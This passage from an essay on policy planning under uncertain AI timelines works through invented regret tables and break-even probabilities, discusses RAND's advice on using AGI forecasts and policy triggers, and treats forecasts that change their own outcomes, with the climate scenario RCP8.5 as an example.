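Nakicenovic opposed using probabilities in 2001, but the essay he wrote with Lempert three years later gives them a smaller role. The usual method is to predict first and then choose the plan with the best average result. Lempert and colleagues suggest starting with a plan, testing it in thousands of possible futures, and finding the ones in which it does badly. The planner then asks how likely those futures would have to be before she should drop the plan. In one earlier study, the choice of how fast to cut emissions depended on the chances of drastic damage and of a highly variable climate, and hardly at all on the other uncertainties.

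In an invented example, a government can spend $100 billion now on preparing for transformative AI, or almost nothing. If the AI arrives early, it does $1 trillion of damage to an unprepared country and $300 billion to a prepared one. If it arrives late, the government has time to prepare later, so the early spending is wasted. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the scenario that occurs.

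| | Transformative AI arrives early | Transformative AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy preparation | Costs $400 billion (regret 0) | Costs $100 billion (regret $100 billion) |
| Light preparation | Costs $1,000 billion (regret $600 billion) | Costs 0 (regret 0) |

Write p for the probability that AI arrives early, C for the cost of preparing and B for the damage that preparation prevents if AI does arrive early. Light preparation has a regret of B − C in the early future, and heavy preparation has a regret of C in the late one. The two choices are equally good on average when

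p × (B − C) = (1 − p) × C

which simplifies to p = C / B. Here that is 100/700, or about 14%.

Two advisers who put the chance of early arrival at 30% and 80% therefore don't need to settle their disagreement for this decision, since either estimate justifies heavy preparation. If their estimates are 5% and 30%, what the government should do depends on which one it accepts. Kokotajlo's move to a median of December 2030 would have made no difference to a government that counted anything before 2031 as early, because he still gave early arrival a 50% chance.

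The break-even point also depends on the costs, which people may dispute just as much.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| No change | 14% |
| Preparation prevents half as much damage | 29% |
| Preparation costs three times as much | 43% |
| Both of these | 86% |
| Preparation keeps 80% of its value if AI arrives late | 3% |

Someone who calls short timelines absurd may really think that the proposed preparations wouldn't work. If heavy preparation made things worse, for instance by starting an arms race, no probability of early AI would justify it.

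The more damage preparation would prevent, the closer the break-even probability is to zero. If preparation prevented a thousand times as much damage for the same price, a chance of 0.014% would be enough. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed AGI forecasting for RAND, warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution. They point out that regulation causes losses that are hard to see, such as research and small companies that never get started. A planner who assumes very large damage should also estimate carefully how much of it a particular measure would prevent.

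Some planners try to avoid probabilities by choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret. In the first table, that option is heavy preparation, whose regret is never more than $100 billion. But with two options and two futures, this rule always leads to the same choice as giving each future a 50% chance. A 50% chance may be reasonable if "early" means before 2035, but if it means before next March, the planner has in effect made a very bold forecast without noticing.

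### RAND's advice on using forecasts

Sarma and colleagues at RAND want officials to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one date. Military planners don't wait to agree on the probability of a war over Taiwan before preparing for one. They pick contingencies that are plausible, would matter a lot and would be hard to handle, especially those that nobody has prepared for. Sarma and colleagues think agencies should treat the early arrival of AGI the same way.

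They separate investments that are worth making whenever AGI arrives from policies that make sense only if it arrives at certain times. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. These resemble the last row of the table above, where preparation keeps most of its value and the break-even point is 3%. The second group includes strict near-term safety rules, which make sense only if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense only if it isn't.

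Different decisions also need different evidence. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it. A government can wait for signs of displacement before it helps displaced workers, but it has to start building the systems that deliver the help sooner, because they take years to build.

Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers for officials to reconsider everything that depends on dates. Their two examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising plans that assume AGI is far away.

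The value of a trigger depends on whether it works in time. Suppose the government in the example spends $30 billion now and the other $70 billion only if a trigger fires. If AI comes early and the trigger works, the late start leads to $450 billion of damage, which brings the total cost to $550 billion. If AI comes late, the government has spent only $30 billion. This staged plan is the best of the three whenever the chance of early AI is between about 6% and 32%, so people can disagree considerably about that chance and still favor the same plan. But if the trigger fails half the time and the first $30 billion does no good without the rest, the staged plan is best only between about 12.5% and 15%.

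There are reasons to expect policy triggers to fail. The share of AI research that AI has automated is known mainly to the companies, which have competitive reasons to keep it private. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still had to leave out most of its best evidence when it published. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, and see them mostly as a way to organise regular reassessment. That seems too modest for the cases they worry about most. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. A trigger can easily have as little effect if officials haven't agreed in advance who will meet and which options they will consider.

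The review has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It assumes that investment and progress in AI will continue, and its recommendations are mainly for the United States. It isn't a systematic literature review, and language models wrote most of the prose, which the researchers then checked. More seriously, some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and if they are right, most of the recommended preparations won't be ready in time. The researchers take this as a reason to start at once with whatever can be done quickly.

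They also say that an official learns little from a 20% forecast of some event about whether a particular policy would change that figure. They would like forecasters to answer conditional questions about policies instead. They are right, but those answers are harder to get, as the earlier treaty example shows.

### Do robust plans exist?

After criticising the model behind AI 2027, titotal advised readers to look for plans robust to extreme uncertainty about AI and to avoid actions that could "blow up in your face" if they turn out to be badly wrong.

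Someone who works on AI governance wrote a reply that accepts most of the technical criticism but not this advice. They argue that most people have done nothing about AI, and that extreme uncertainty should include a real chance of AGI within their lifetimes, so keeping the same job and savings is also a bet, based on the unstated assumption that not much will change. They also consider saving less for a few years or delaying having children a reasonable hedge that people can recover from. That is true only of some people, since a few years can matter a great deal to someone who wants children.

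The reply's stronger argument is that robust plans may not exist in AI governance, or may not be much good. The political options over the next two to five years differ greatly from those over several decades. Someone who expects AGI soon might go straight into state politics or work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade becoming an expert. The numbers below, again invented, show how much good a graduate might do.

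| | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Goes into politics now | 10 | 2 |
| Spends years building expertise | 1 | 10 |
| Does half of each | 4 | 4 |

The mixed plan is the safest, since it never scores below 4, but it is never the best on average. Politics is best if the chance of an early arrival is above 47%, and expertise is best if it is lower. The dispute about timelines matters here because two forecasters who put that chance at 40% and 60% would give her opposite advice.

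A group of graduates can do better by splitting up than by having everyone do half of each. With half going into politics and half building expertise, they average 5.5 if AGI comes early and 6 if it comes late. titotal's advice may therefore suit a funder or a government, which can back several plans at once, better than it suits one person choosing a career. Even then, deciding how many people should do each takes at least a rough idea of the probabilities.

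The philosopher Toby Ord argues for broad timelines, which spread the probability of AGI's arrival over many years because the evidence can't narrow it further. He thinks people should plan for the whole spread. He also rejects the scientific habit of staying silent until the evidence is strong, since policymakers facing such high stakes need whatever partial evidence there is. He suggests telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This gives officials a reason to prepare for an early arrival without planning only for that.

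People often plan around the median instead. The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, complains that some people drop projects that would do the most good in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones. The invented timeline near the start of this report has its median in 2029, but it gives a 43% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by the end of that year. A project that would do the most good in 2029 therefore loses some of its expected value, but far from all of it.

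The same campaigner thinks most new forecasts shouldn't change what anyone does, and that a plan which depends on every update is probably too fragile. On this view, calling for a pause makes sense whether AGI is two years away or ten. The case for a pause does depend less on dates than the case for most policies, but it also requires that governments can enforce the pause and that the danger it prevents outweighs what people lose by waiting for AI's benefits. Dates affect that comparison, because a pause that starts long before the danger may have to last much longer. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that forecasts also help to persuade people who don't yet think the danger is close.

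### Scenarios that change what happens

A forecast about AI can affect the outcome it predicts by changing what companies and governments do. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Chip companies began to plan around it because any company that fell behind would lose to rivals, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Stories can have faster effects. The Citrini memo, for example, may have moved share prices within a day.

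Publishing a warning can make the outcome it describes less likely. Suppose an author thinks AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does. If a slowdown is 10% likely, the overall risk is 55%. If the author's scenario frightens governments enough to make a slowdown 40% likely, the overall risk falls to 40%. The 55% estimate could still have been correct before people read the scenario.

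Acting on a scenario makes it harder to judge later. If governments slow AI development and no disaster follows, the 60% forecast was never tested, and the author can reasonably say so. But almost any author whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim that the warning worked. Readers can assess that claim by checking whether the slowdown happened, and whether it came before events began to depart from the scenario. The author can help by publishing two forecasts at the start, one that assumes nobody responds and one that includes the likely response.

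A scenario can also help to cause what it warns about. Some readers worried that hawks would use AI 2027, which depicts a stolen model and a race, to justify a more hostile policy towards China. If a race does follow, the scenario will look prophetic, even though it may have helped to cause the race.

Bayes' rule shows how much to discount such a success. Suppose a reader gives the author's view a 30% chance of being right, and thinks a race is 80% likely under that view and 40% likely under the rival one. A race should raise her confidence in the author's view to 46%. But if the scenario's popularity made a race 60% likely even under the rival view, a race should raise her confidence only to 36%.

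There has now been this kind of argument about the climate scenario RCP8.5. In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that its emissions "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* reports that President Trump declared that the UN's projections had been "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The climate scientist Andrew King, in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (2026), instead credits action on climate change.

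Trump's criticism fails because RCP8.5 was a worst case for a world without climate policy, and the world adopted some climate policy. How much credit that policy deserves depends on how likely RCP8.5 was without it, a probability the scenario's creators declined to give. If the chance was only 5%, as the experts in Hausfather's survey thought, policy can have lowered it by at most five percentage points. If it was 35%, policy may have lowered it by much more.
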